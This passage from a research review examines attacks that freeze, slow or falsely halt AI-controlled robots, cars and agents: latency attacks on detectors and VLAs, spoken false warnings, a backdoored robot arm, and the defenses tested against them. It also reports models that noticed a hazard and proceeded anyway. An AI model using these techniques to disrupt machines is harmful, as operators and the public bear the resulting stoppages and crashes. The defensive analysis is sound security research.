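In this formula, H is the length of the chunk, s is the number of planned steps between requests, d is the delay in steps, and r is the robot's speed relative to the plan. With a chunk of 20 steps and a new request after every 8, a robot moving at normal speed can tolerate a delay of 6 steps, or 0.3 seconds. If it moves twice as fast, it uses up the chunk sooner and can tolerate a delay of only 3 steps. Chen's method speeds robots up in this way to save time. In his simulated tests with π0.5, it completed 33 percent more tasks in the same time than the best alternative.

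Many VLAs may be hard to slow down through their inputs. The standard versions of π0, π0.5 and GR00T, for example, have no end-of-sequence token to delay, and they refine each chunk of actions in a fixed number of steps, so planning time doesn't depend on the camera image. An attacker would have to slow something else the robot depends on, such as a language model that gives the VLA its instructions, a speech recognizer or a shared server.

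### What the robot does while it waits

When a chunk runs out, the robot needs a fallback policy. Chen's software holds the arm in position, and the synchronous robots in Wen and colleagues' tests also keep their last gripper command. An arm holding a bowl can usually wait like this without harm. The delay then has the same visible result as a denial-of-action attack, even though the model has been computing the whole time.

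A car can't hold its position at highway speed. If it continues with its last plan, it drives on old information, as may have happened in some of the SlowTrack crashes. Gu and colleagues point out that a car programmed to make a controlled stop would turn the same delay into a loss of service instead of a collision. The amplification factor would be the same for both cars. Stopping can also be dangerous, as the stranded taxis in Wuhan show.

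Software agents can also act on old information. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, explains that windows can change and permission requests can appear while an agent is deciding what to do. If an agent takes a screenshot and needs several seconds to choose where to click, another button may have moved to that spot by the time it clicks. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The survey doesn't measure how often it happens. A form that stays the same is like the stationary objects in the robot tests, since a slow agent can still fill it in, while a notice that appears mid-task is more like the moving plate.

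## How are these attacks tested, and have they happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on a model by itself, often with one image or one decision at a time. Some tests have used a simulated car or robot, and a few have used physical machines. Outside the laboratory, people have deliberately disrupted robotaxis with traffic cones and a crowd of customers, and a power cut that knocked out traffic lights left many robotaxis stuck. None of these events involved altered images or false warnings.

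### From one image to a working fleet

The simplest test gives a model one image or asks it for one decision, then checks the output. A more demanding test lets the model control a simulated machine, so that each action changes its next input. Tests on physical machines add real sensors, lighting and noise. The strongest evidence would come from a deployed fleet operating with remote staff, customers and the public.

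| Level of evidence | Examples | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One image or decision | FreezeVLA, Hidden Tail, most of Steinberg and Gal's trials | How long the disruption lasts and whether the task fails |
| Simulated control loop | SlowTrack, the landing drone that a sign misled | Whether the attack works through real sensors |
| Physical machine | Bühler and Schutera's poisoned robot arm, CP-FREEZER's vehicle testbed | Whether an operator's other safeguards would limit the damage |
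| Fleet at work | None of these attacks | |

An attack can lose or gain effect from one level to the next. Gu and colleagues cite research on cars in which an attack had to fool the object detector more than 98 percent of the time to change what the tracker reported, because trackers ignore brief mistakes. SlowTrack's false objects, by contrast, accumulate in the tracker's memory across images, a buildup that a test with a single image would miss.

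Some studies fall between two levels. In Steinberg and Gal's longer conversations, the model saw its own earlier answers, but the images were static. Burbano and colleagues put printed signs in front of a small robotic car, but measured their success rates on photographs taken from the car's position. Huang and colleagues confirmed their attack on a physical robot, but they aimed to make it move dangerously rather than stop.

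An attack that sounds physical may not have been tested physically. Groundswell's designers propose putting their pattern on a sticker on the camera lens or projecting it onto a surface ahead of the car. According to Gu and colleagues, the whole evaluation used digital images, and the patterns were not optimized for physical use. When a study reports both a physical attack and a delay on real hardware, the two results may also come from separate experiments, according to the survey.

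Software agents are easier than robots to test in a realistic setting. Shapira and colleagues attacked agents that people could use, including OpenAI's Operator, but did so on a website they had built themselves, where nobody depended on the result.

More realistic tests usually cover fewer cases. Bühler and Schutera's experiment is the best physical evidence that an attacker can make a robot arm freeze on command, but it covers only one arm and one task. A researcher with only a model and a collection of images can try thousands of scenes, which makes it easier to find out why an attack works.

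### Fair comparisons and complete counts

An attack's success rate means little without a control, which should be a harmless input that resembles the attack as closely as possible. For a false warning, a good control would be an irrelevant remark of the same length at the same point in the task. Steinberg and Gal compared attacked trials with trials that had no added phrase, so any unexpected speech might have caused some of the disruption they measured. Bühler and Schutera used a better control because they also tried their trigger word on an unpoisoned model.

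The right control for a latency attack is the original image or question, before the attacker changed it. Gu and colleagues add that researchers must not choose controls to match the length or delay of the attacked output. Suppose an attack makes a model write 1,500 tokens instead of 80. If the researcher compares this with harmless questions that also need 1,500 tokens, the attack will seem to have no effect.

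A test should also count every way the agent loses time. DSR comes closer to doing this than FreezeVLA's score, but neither measures how much work a robot would finish in an hour. To measure that, researchers need to run whole tasks and record how many the robot completes, how long they take and how often a person has to restart it.

But a robot that ignored every warning would do very well on such a test. Researchers therefore also need to measure hazard response, which is how often the agent still reacts correctly to a real danger. Yeke and colleagues criticize earlier work on robot jailbreaks for a similar gap. Those studies measured how well a defense blocked harmful commands, but neglected whether the robot could still carry out safe ones. RoboJailBench uses two scores:

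security rate = 1 − average ASR over all the attacks tested

utility rate = share of harmless instructions that the model agrees to carry out

A model that refuses everything scores 100 percent on security and zero on utility. To adapt this design to false alarms, researchers could show the robot the same room twice, with the same spoken warning each time but a real fire in only one scene. A good robot would respond to the fire and keep working in the other scene. RoboJailBench doesn't include such pairs.

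### Deadlines, sample sizes and costs

Tests of latency attacks should state the deadline and the fallback policy, since the same delay could mean a short pause for one machine and a crash for another. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many more deadlines the system misses:

added misses = share missed under attack − share missed normally

A ratio can be misleading here. An attack that raises the share of missed deadlines from 0.1 to 1 percent has a ratio of 10, while a far more damaging attack that raises it from 10 to 60 percent has a ratio of only 6. If the system normally meets every deadline, the ratio is undefined.

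Small experiments need confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. When Malla and Siby tried to trap web agents in a loop of requests, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never crashed in 12 runs with ordinary instructions. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result is 0 to about 26 percent, so the attack could still crash one run in five. Bühler and Schutera's most heavily poisoned model failed in all 90 trials with the trigger word, which gives an interval of about 96 to 100 percent. That interval applies only to the trained model they tested, and repeating the training might produce a weaker backdoor.

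These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which Dorzhiev's nearly identical runs were not. Gu and colleagues make the similar point about delays that timing one image 100 times shows how much the computer's speed varies, but not whether the attack works on other images.

Gu and colleagues separate the attacker's one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and they count failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p, so an attack that works 10 percent of the time costs ten times as much per success as one that always works. An attacker can reuse a five-dollar speaker many times, but FreezeVLA has a low cost per attempt only if the same altered image keeps working.

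Few studies report the resources an attacker uses. Gu and colleagues name DeepSloth, the attack that sends images to the cloud, as a rare exception. DeepSloth's figure of 1.5 to 5 compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends preparing each image. Readers could easily mistake this figure for an amplification factor.

### A skeptical re-test of detector attacks

The most thorough independent check of published latency attacks is *Latency NMS Attacks*, in which Monteuuis and colleagues tested whether attacks on object detectors would work in realistic conditions. NMS stands for non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. The researchers developed an evaluation framework, EVADE, and applied it to the four NMS attacks whose code was public: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. Gu and colleagues report that the tests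 covered 15 models from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, 7 hardware platforms and 114 sets of altered images.

Attacks made for one YOLO model did not work on other versions, or on larger or smaller models of the same version. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly which model a car uses. Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges each use one pattern meant to work on any image, but these patterns failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after a model was converted to another file format, and Overload also worked after a common form of compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely.

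*Overload* (2023) had already reported that its attack didn't transfer between models in the YOLOv5 family. Attackers can try to get around this by building the attack against several detectors at once. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports that this increased delays by a factor of about 200 on the detectors used to build the attack. But an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses could only include it by luck, and adding more detectors can weaken the attack.

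Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that the delays were too short to matter for the tasks they considered. As Gu and colleagues explain, Monteuuis's team based this conclusion on how long NMS took with different numbers of artificial boxes, rather than timing every attack on every platform. They compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On graphics processors, NMS stayed within these limits even with the maximum number of boxes the detectors could supply. On ordinary processors, the result depended on the model. YOLOv5 can pass 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough to cause a delay of 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 can pass only 8,000, which kept the delay under half a second.

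An attack can be harmless by the time limits used in EVADE and still make a system fall behind its camera. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents a way of training detectors to resist latency attacks. Gu and colleagues report that this training raised the speed of an attacked detector on a small onboard computer from 13 to 43 images per second. At 13 images per second, each image takes about 77 milliseconds, which is within a 100-millisecond limit but too slow for a camera that delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds.

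### What the number of boxes shows

EVADE tested the four attacks with lower limits on the number of boxes a detector can return per image. The software that runs YOLO models sets this limit to 300 by default, but the original studies of the attacks had raised it to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. At the default limit, the attacked detector returned between 152 and 300 boxes. When the researchers lowered the limit to 10, it returned 6 to 8, close to the 5 it returned for harmless images.

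Gu and colleagues point out that the low box count doesn't show that the detector ran any faster. At this setting, the software never returns more than 10 boxes, whatever the attack does, and it applies that limit only after NMS has compared all the boxes. To measure a reduction in work, the researchers would have to count the boxes that enter NMS or time the step itself. A limit of 10 would also discard detections of real cars and pedestrians on a busy street.

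Two other defenses process the image before the detector receives it. One is a program that removes adversarial changes, and the other is ordinary JPEG compression. The program brought the number of boxes back to normal for all four attacks on the three models for which Gu and colleagues give results. JPEG compression was less reliable, leaving 55 boxes for Overload on one model and 64 for Daedalus on another. Because they act before NMS, these defenses probably do reduce the work, but the researchers again counted only the boxes that came out.

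Neither defense was tested against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. In a test of GateDrain, which sends easy images to an overloaded cloud model, an adapted attack defeated all twelve simple image-processing defenses tested, including JPEG compression. So EVADE's results show only that the two defenses stop the published attacks.

Limiting the number of boxes helps the next stage, because the tracker receives fewer new objects per image. But the tracker also stores old objects, so if it keeps each unmatched one for 30 images, even a limit of 10 boxes could let about 300 false objects accumulate. Gu and colleagues report that SlowTrack still worked with a limit of 500 boxes. *TrackShield* (2026), which presents a defense for trackers, cites EVADE's findings as a reason to test each attack at the resource it exhausts, which for SlowTrack is the tracker's memory of objects.

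EVADE also covered only one family of detectors and left out DetStorm, a projector attack presented by Muller, Song and colleagues in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Monteuuis co-wrote that paper, but the EVADE team didn't include the attack because its code wasn't public. They argued that DetStorm would share the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, which may be right but would need to be tested.

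The re-test is still good evidence that a published slowdown depends on the model, settings and hardware as well as the attack, and can disappear when any of these changes. Monteuuis and colleagues go further and call the attacks "just fantasy" in their current form, which is too strong because they estimated the delays indirectly. Researchers could usefully re-test FreezeVLA as well, by trying its altered images on other versions of the same VLA, after compression, and with a different camera.

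### Traffic cones and a crowd of customers

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco used a much simpler method to stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The activists belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, and they targeted cars operated by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

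The cone protest was a deliberate attack on availability, and it worked because the car's own software kept it from driving. Outsiders can't tell whether a trained model or a fixed rule was responsible. In either case, the cone was a real object in the wrong place, so the protest was closer to blocking a robot's path than to deceiving it with a false warning. The car couldn't remove the cone itself, but recovery took seconds once a person arrived.

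In 2025, a prankster in San Francisco organized people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. By the organizer's account, about 50 people took part, and the cars left after a few minutes when nobody got in. The prank resembled a classic denial-of-service attack, but it tied up cars and road space instead of bandwidth. Every order was valid by itself, and nobody had to mislead an AI model. Limiting the number of cars sent to one street would be a better defense than improving the cars' perception.

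### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire, not an attack, led to the Waymo stoppages of December 20, 2025. The fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, according to a Waymo passage quoted by Stanford CIS, a center for the study of technology law.

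Waymo's cars in San Francisco overwhelmed the company's remote staff by sending too many requests at once. The cars' software sometimes requests a "confirmation check" when it is uncertain about crossing a dark junction. These requests contributed to the overload, but a natural event caused the surge, and nothing had deceived the software. GateDrain exploits a similar arrangement, in which uncertain cases go to a shared resource with little spare capacity.

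The published counts differ in what they measure. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the count of nearly 1,600 stops comes from Waymo's data. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the company's cars entered the affected area that day, so the larger figures must count stops rather than cars, and some cars stopped more than once.

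According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's phone line for first responders.

Recovery took most of a day. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. on Saturday that it was suspending service, and said on Sunday afternoon that its fleet was back on the roads. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the meantime the company told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, about 4 percent of the stoppages, and first responders moved at least two of those cars. Waymo later announced a software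 update that would give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

A test of a single car could not have revealed all of these problems. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which raises the question of what cars do when they can't reach remote staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Such proof would have to cover the whole fleet, its staff and the telephone lines.

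### Has hostile input stopped a language-model robot at work?

The San Francisco events do not show whether these attacks have happened outside the laboratory. The power cut had no attacker, the prank did not deceive a model, and the cones were real obstacles. Steinberg and Gal stopped a household robot with spoken warnings, and Dorzhiev stopped a wheeled robot with false sensor readings, but both did so in simulation. It remains an open question whether anyone has done the same to a robot in service.

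News reports are a poor guide to whether these attacks have happened outside the laboratory. A warehouse robot that stops after a false warning may get no attention, unlike a robotaxi that blocks a junction. The operator might record a safety stop and restart the robot. To recognize an attack, the operator would need the transcript and camera images from just before the stop, and a way to check whether the reported danger was real.

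## Can a robot ignore false alarms and still obey real ones?

A robot can't tell a false alarm from a real one by the words alone, because an attacker can use the same words a worker would shout. Steinberg and Gal tried to solve this by rewriting the model's instructions. The robot stopped less often, but it often lost time in other ways and may have become less responsive to real dangers. In principle, evidence from outside the transcript, such as a motor's temperature, could distinguish the two, but nobody appears to have tested this against false spoken warnings.

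### Seven sets of instructions

Steinberg and Gal tested seven system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One is the plain household role, which treats audio as trustworthy, and each of the other six adds a rule. The table gives averages over the four models for the five strongest phrases, with the DSR averages calculated from the paper's per-model figures.

| Rule for spoken warnings | Average hard stops (%) | Average DSR (%) |
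|---|---|---|
| None (audio trusted) | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Don't stop because of audio alone; continue cautiously and alert the operator | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0 | 42.3 |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7 | 40.9 |
| Require at least three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 |

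The four checks cover what the camera shows, what exactly the audio said, whether the warning is plausible and what happened earlier.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Requiring three signals cut Gemini's stop rate from 71.0 percent to zero but lowered InternVL's only from 45.0 to 30.0 percent. The camera rule lowered Gemini's rate to 13.0 percent but raised InternVL's to 71.0 percent. If a developer tested the camera rule on Gemini and then switched to InternVL, the robot would be easier to stop than it would be without the rule.

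The camera rule may have had little to check, because the five strongest phrases in the study's rankings are all commands to stop, and none describes a danger. A picture of a kitchen without a fire contradicts a fire warning but not the word "stop".

Steinberg and Gal point out that the model can't follow the voice rule, because a text transcript doesn't contain the speaker's voice. InternVL and Qwen3-VL stopped more often with this rule than without it.

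The three-signal rule has the best average, but these trials apparently used one phrase each, so a model that followed the rule would never have stopped. It is probably also the easiest rule to defeat, because an attacker could play three phrases. The rule depends on timing, which the published transcript format doesn't include. A worker who has time to shout only once would get no response.

### When stops turn into waiting

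The rule to distrust audio reduced Qwen3-VL's hard stops from 84.0 to 10.0 percent, but DSR rose from 96.0 to 98.0 percent. Most of the stops became acknowledgements. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defenses change the form of the disruption but don't remove it.

This conclusion looks weaker after subtracting the control rate of 66.5 percent, which leaves 31.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the disruption would therefore have happened without an attack. The exact figure is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper Qwen3-VL's control rate never exceeds 59.8 percent.

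For Qwen3-VL, the paper reports a net DSR of 61.1 points when the model trusts audio and 32.3 points when it distrusts audio. By that measure, the rule roughly halved the attack's disruption, but the robot still wasted many of its turns in ordinary operation.

The experimental setup may explain some of this waste. In two of the three delivery methods for the phrases, the operator's own requests also reached the model through the audio log. A model that treats all audio as untrusted then has no instruction it is allowed to follow, so it could reasonably acknowledge the request and do nothing.

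The other models show this pattern less clearly. On Gemini, distrusting audio cut DSR from 77.0 to 5.0 percent, so the stops did not return in another form. On InternVL, DSR fell only from 45.0 to 34.0 percent, and most of the remaining cases were still hard stops.

Waiting was more widespread in the four-turn conversations. With the distrust rule, no model stopped in more than 16.5 percent of attacked turns, but DSR ranged from 30.7 percent for Gemini to 78.7 percent for InternVL. The paper gives no control rates for these conversations, so it's unclear how much of the disruption the attack caused.

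DSR also counts some obedient responses as failures. Under one rule, the model must alert the operator instead of stopping. Since the model can choose only one action per turn, following the rule counts as a disruption. If the software let the robot send a message while it kept working, the same response would disrupt the task very little.

### What counted as a real danger?

Steinberg and Gal's main claim is that every rule that reduced false stops also reduced hazard response. They report that with the distrust rule, hazard response was below 7 percent for all four models and 0.6 percent for GPT-5-Nano. A drop is plausible, since the rule forbids the model to act on spoken warnings. But the paper never clearly defines a genuine hazard. One passage reports the response to danger phrases in trials "without injection", which should have contained no such phrases.

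If a genuine hazard was just one of the danger phrases, the trade-off follows partly from the definition. Imagine two trials with the same picture, transcript and instructions, where the only difference is that the researchers call one warning real and the other false. The model has to respond to both at the same rate:

P(stop | real warning) = P(stop | false warning)

No model could tell these trials apart, however capable it was or whatever instructions it had. The result would show that the model lacked the information it needed, but not that it would have ignored that information if given it.

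The size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper gives no table of hazard response for the undefended robot. The seven danger phrases caused a hard stop in only about 5 percent of trials in one of the audio routes, averaged over all models and instructions. A hazard response below 7 percent might therefore not be a drop if the measure counts only stops, but it would be a large drop if the measure also counts calling a human, which is often the right reaction to a gas leak.

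A test would avoid this problem if it used two scenes that differed only in whether a real danger was present, and two existing benchmarks could supply the scenes. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) places hazards, such as fire and tripping risks, in a simulated home, and the agent must remove them while completing a household task. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) presents images of a situation and distinguishes six kinds of response, including asking a question, continuing within limits and handing over to a human.

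The test would need to record both the model's hazard predictions and the robot's actions. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), GPT-4o controlled a robot that had to light a candle with nothing flammable nearby. The model wrongly predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 runs, but the robot lit the candle safely in all 100. In another task, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B had to cut fruit near a person's hand. Both models identified the hazard in every run but cut the fruit anyway, without asking for help to move the hand.

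### When is stopping the right decision?

Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh false stops against missed dangers. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_stop the cost of stopping for no reason, and C_miss the cost of continuing when the danger is real. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_stop, and the expected cost of continuing is p × C_miss. The robot should stop if

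p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

Suppose a needless stop costs $500 and a missed danger costs $1,000,000. The robot should stop whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 500/1,000,500, or about 0.05 percent. If a shouted warning has a 1 percent chance of being true, the expected cost is $10,000 for continuing and $495 for stopping. The robot should therefore stop, even though 99 of 100 such stops will be unnecessary.

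Further evidence can reverse the decision. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(reading | danger) / P(reading | no danger)

Suppose someone shouts that the motor is overheating, but an independent temperature sensor reads normal. If the sensor reads normal for 1 percent of overheating motors and almost all healthy ones, the likelihood ratio is about 0.01. Multiplying the original odds of danger, 1 to 99, by 0.01 gives about 1 to 9,900, a probability of about 0.01 percent. The expected cost of continuing is then about $100, compared with about $500 for stopping, so the robot should continue.

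A less reliable sensor might not justify continuing. With a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the probability of danger would be about 0.1 percent, and the robot should still stop. In this example, the ratio has to be below about 0.05 for the robot to continue.

The evidence also has to be independent of the attacker. A second spoken warning adds little information if the same loudspeaker can produce both.

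With these costs, a robot that has no other evidence does better to stop at every warning until there are about 2,000 false warnings for each real one. At that ratio, the false stops cost about $1,000,000, as much as one missed danger. An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage even to a robot that made the best possible use of the transcript.

All these costs are invented, and real ones depend heavily on the robot's surroundings. If a needless stop cost $50,000, perhaps because the robot was a taxi on a busy elevated road, the threshold would be about 4.8 percent, so a 1 percent chance of danger would no longer justify stopping. The rule also holds only if stopping always prevents the harm and the robot can only stop or keep going. Slowing down while it checks a sensor might be better than either.

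### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with stored samples from authorized people. Steinberg and Gal recommend doing this in the speech-recognition software, before the words reach the language model, because the audio is still available there. They did not test this approach.

An attacker might get past the check with a recording or imitation of an authorized voice. Li and colleagues include attacks on speaker verification in their survey of threats to robots. The check would also fail if the attacker controlled the transcription service that performs it. Running the check on the robot would avoid the second problem.

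Even perfect speaker verification would leave the robot with a hard choice when a stranger reports a fire. A recognized voice makes a warning more credible, but an unknown voice is only weak evidence that the warning is false, since visitors notice dangers too. Speaker verification is therefore more useful for ordinary commands than for emergencies. A robot can refuse a new task from a stranger, but it shouldn't ignore a stranger who says someone's hand is caught in the machine.

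### Labeling the source of a warning

Software can also label each piece of text to show the model where it came from. This is the only architectural defense that Steinberg and Gal's experiments partly tested. Labels reduced InternVL's stop rate from 11.8 to 4.9 percent, averaged over all phrases and instructions. They made almost no difference to GPT-5-Nano, whose rate went from 6.7 to 6.5 percent. Gemini's rate rose from 8.1 to 10.4 percent and Qwen3-VL's from 12.2 to 14.0 percent.

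This test is hard to interpret because the paper describes the labels inconsistently. Its list of deployment modes marks the operator as verified and the attacker as unknown, but an appendix suggests that some of the attacker's phrases carried the verified operator's label. If so, there would be no reason to expect the labels to help.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the attacker's phrase appeared in the trials with typed messages, which had the lowest stop rates. It was in the operator's typed message according to the discussion, but in the audio log according to the list of deployment modes. If the list is right, giving the operator a separate channel made the attack much less effective, which would be one of the study's most encouraging results for defenders.

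A label works only if the software assigns it correctly and the model uses it. Developers also have to prevent an attacker's speech from producing text that looks like a label. A safer design would keep labels outside the text and have an ordinary program control which sources can trigger which actions.

Steinberg and Gal suggest two further defenses that they did not test. One is a separate classifier that screens the transcript, but if it sees only the text, it faces the same problem as the language model. The other is to train the model on examples of false warnings in which the right answer is to continue. This could make the model less responsive to real warnings, and developers would have to repeat the training whenever they replaced the model.

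### Comparing the warning with other sensors

The decision rule implies that the robot should check a warning against its own sensors. A temperature sensor can test a claim about the motor's temperature, and a proximity sensor can test a claim that a hand is in the workspace. An ordinary program could compare the warning with the sensor readings and either give the language model the result or decide by itself whether the robot should stop.

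Steinberg and Gal identify the lack of such readings as one cause of the problem, but they did not test a robot that had them. Their closest experiment was the camera rule, which relied on the language model to do the checking. *ResponsibleRobotBench* gives a reason to prefer a fixed program for this, since two of the models it tested recognized a danger and then failed to act on it.

This defense works only for dangers that the sensors can detect. A normal motor temperature doesn't rule out a gas leak, and a proximity sensor on a robot's arm may not detect a child behind the robot's base. People shout warnings partly because they notice things that machines miss. The program therefore needs rules for which sensor can test which claim, and it must not treat a normal reading from an irrelevant sensor as evidence of safety.

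A bare command to stop is harder to check because it makes no specific claim. The robot could pause briefly, check all its sensors and ask the operator what is wrong. An attacker could still waste time by repeating the command, but each repetition would delay the robot less than a full stop would.

The attacker might also falsify the sensor readings, as Dorzhiev did to stop a simulated robot. False readings could hide a real danger by making a true warning look false. Falsifying readings takes more access than playing a sound, and separate sensors with their own wiring would make it harder.

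### A safety circuit outside the model

Many industrial robots have safety functions that work independently of the main controller. For example, a laser scanner can detect that a person has come too close and stop the arm directly. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks of this kind, which prevent dangerous movement whatever the language model outputs.

Such a circuit makes it safer for developers to have the model ignore more warnings, although it doesn't itself stop the model from reacting to a false one. In the earlier example, continuing had an expected cost of $10,000. If the circuit prevented 99 percent of the accidents, that cost would fall to $100, and the robot should continue even without a sensor reading that contradicts the warning.

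Nobody appears to have tested this combination against false spoken warnings. It could fail if developers overestimate what the circuit covers. A scanner that detects people won't detect smoke, so a model that ignores all warnings because a scanner is present would ignore a real fire warning. An attacker in the room can also trigger the circuit by stepping in front of the scanner.

Adding more checks can also increase false stops. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarizes a *Science Robotics* paper that calls for clearer rules in system prompts, safety checkpoints at several stages, and training data about safety. Robey, the paper's first author, argues that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that robots controlled by AI need several layers of protection. These proposals are meant to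 prevent injuries, but if each of five independent checkpoints wrongly stopped the robot 1 percent of the time, at least one would do so in about 4.9 percent of cases. Developers can reduce false stops by letting some checks slow the robot or request more information instead of stopping it.

### What an emergency stop has to do

The emergency stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the stop device as a physical control that a person operates by hand. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine.

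A language model that selects "stop" after reading a transcript doesn't meet this description, because it might be slow, misread the words or classify the warning as false. A robot that listens for spoken warnings therefore still needs a physical emergency stop. Making the model less likely to act on speech doesn't have to weaken that emergency stop.

The standard also requires designers to make sure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. This is consistent with the decision rule because the two apply at different times. During design, the designer weighs the consequences of a stop and makes it as harmless as possible, so that a frightened worker doesn't have to weigh them later. For instance, the designer can choose whether the machine loses power immediately or slows down under control first. The standard doesn't apply to machines for which an emergency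 stop would not reduce the risk.

Developers should be cautious about connecting the language model's "stop" to the emergency-stop circuit. A false warning would then leave the robot idle until a person reset it, and the standard's instructions call for an inspection before the reset. An ordinary pause would be much easier to recover from.

### What the 2025 robot standards add

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers its installation and use. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the group that revised the standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

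IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default reliability requirements for some of these functions. An emergency stop must reach at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1. A protective stop, which a device such as a scanner can trigger, must reach the stricter performance level d or safety integrity level 2. Designers can depart from these defaults if they carry out a more detailed risk assessment. The revision also requires a "normal stop" for everyday use, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop routinely.

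In September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonized standards, so manufacturers who follow them can presume they meet the corresponding legal safety requirements for machinery.

IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, also applies in part, because ISO 10218-2 refers to its requirements for hardware and complete systems. Developers would struggle to show that a large language model meets these requirements, since a small change in wording can change its response. It's more practical to keep the model out of the safety function and let a simpler circuit stop the robot.

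### What the standards leave open

The reliability grades concern dangerous failures, such as a protective stop that doesn't work when a person enters the robot's workspace. A robot that stops unnecessarily ten times a day could still meet them. This focus makes sense for preventing injuries, but it doesn't protect operators from an attacker who wants the robot to stop.

The new cybersecurity requirements may not close this gap. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that they apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. A false warning that leaves a sorting arm safely idle might therefore fall outside them. The section headings of the standard's two parts don't mention speech or language models, although more general clauses could apply. The robot's manufacturer or the company that installs it probably has to decide how the robot should treat a stranger's warning.

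The standard also doesn't cover every robot in this research. ISO counts warehouses as industrial workplaces, so the standard would cover a sorting arm like the one in Steinberg and Gal's example. It excludes consumer products, service robots in public places and machines that transport people, so it doesn't cover the household robot in their experiments or driverless taxis. ANSI notes that designers can use the same safety principles for other robots, but a home has no trained operators and no fence around the robot. A household robot may therefore have to rely more on spoken warnings than an industrial one, even though it is harder to control who speaks to it.

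## What limits the harm from frozen, looping and slowed agents?

Limits on computation can keep a slowed model from running for minutes, but they don't help a robot that freezes without doing any extra computation. Its operator needs software that detects when the robot has stopped making progress, and a backup that can take over. Researchers have measured several limits under attack, but they seem to have tested monitors for failing robots only on ordinary failures. The machine's response to a limit or an alarm also matters a lot, because if it always stops, an attacker can halt it just by setting off the alarm.

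### Caps on tokens, steps and time

A token cap ends a model's output after a fixed number of tokens, a step cap ends an agent's task after a fixed number of actions, and a time cap ends whatever is still running after a set time. The invented planner from earlier writes 50 tokens per second and has 2 seconds to answer, so with a cap of 100 tokens it always stops writing on time, whatever image the attacker shows it.

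A capped answer may be useless, though. Hidden Tail's images make a model give a normal answer first, so a cap would mostly remove the extra output that follows. But OverThink adds reasoning before the answer, so a cap could stop the model before it has chosen an action. A cap can also cut off the end of a long plan, so a robot might receive the steps for lifting a hot pan but not for putting it down. Software can reject incomplete plans, but that leaves the robot without a plan.

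Gu and colleagues separate hard caps from methods that only encourage brevity. Concise CoT, an instruction to reason briefly, cut the length of answers by about 48 percent with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve adjusts the model's parameters and shortened solutions to school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens. Both methods save money in normal use, but neither sets a maximum length. An attacker may be able to remove or override the instruction, and a model trained to be brief may still write at length when given a planted puzzle.

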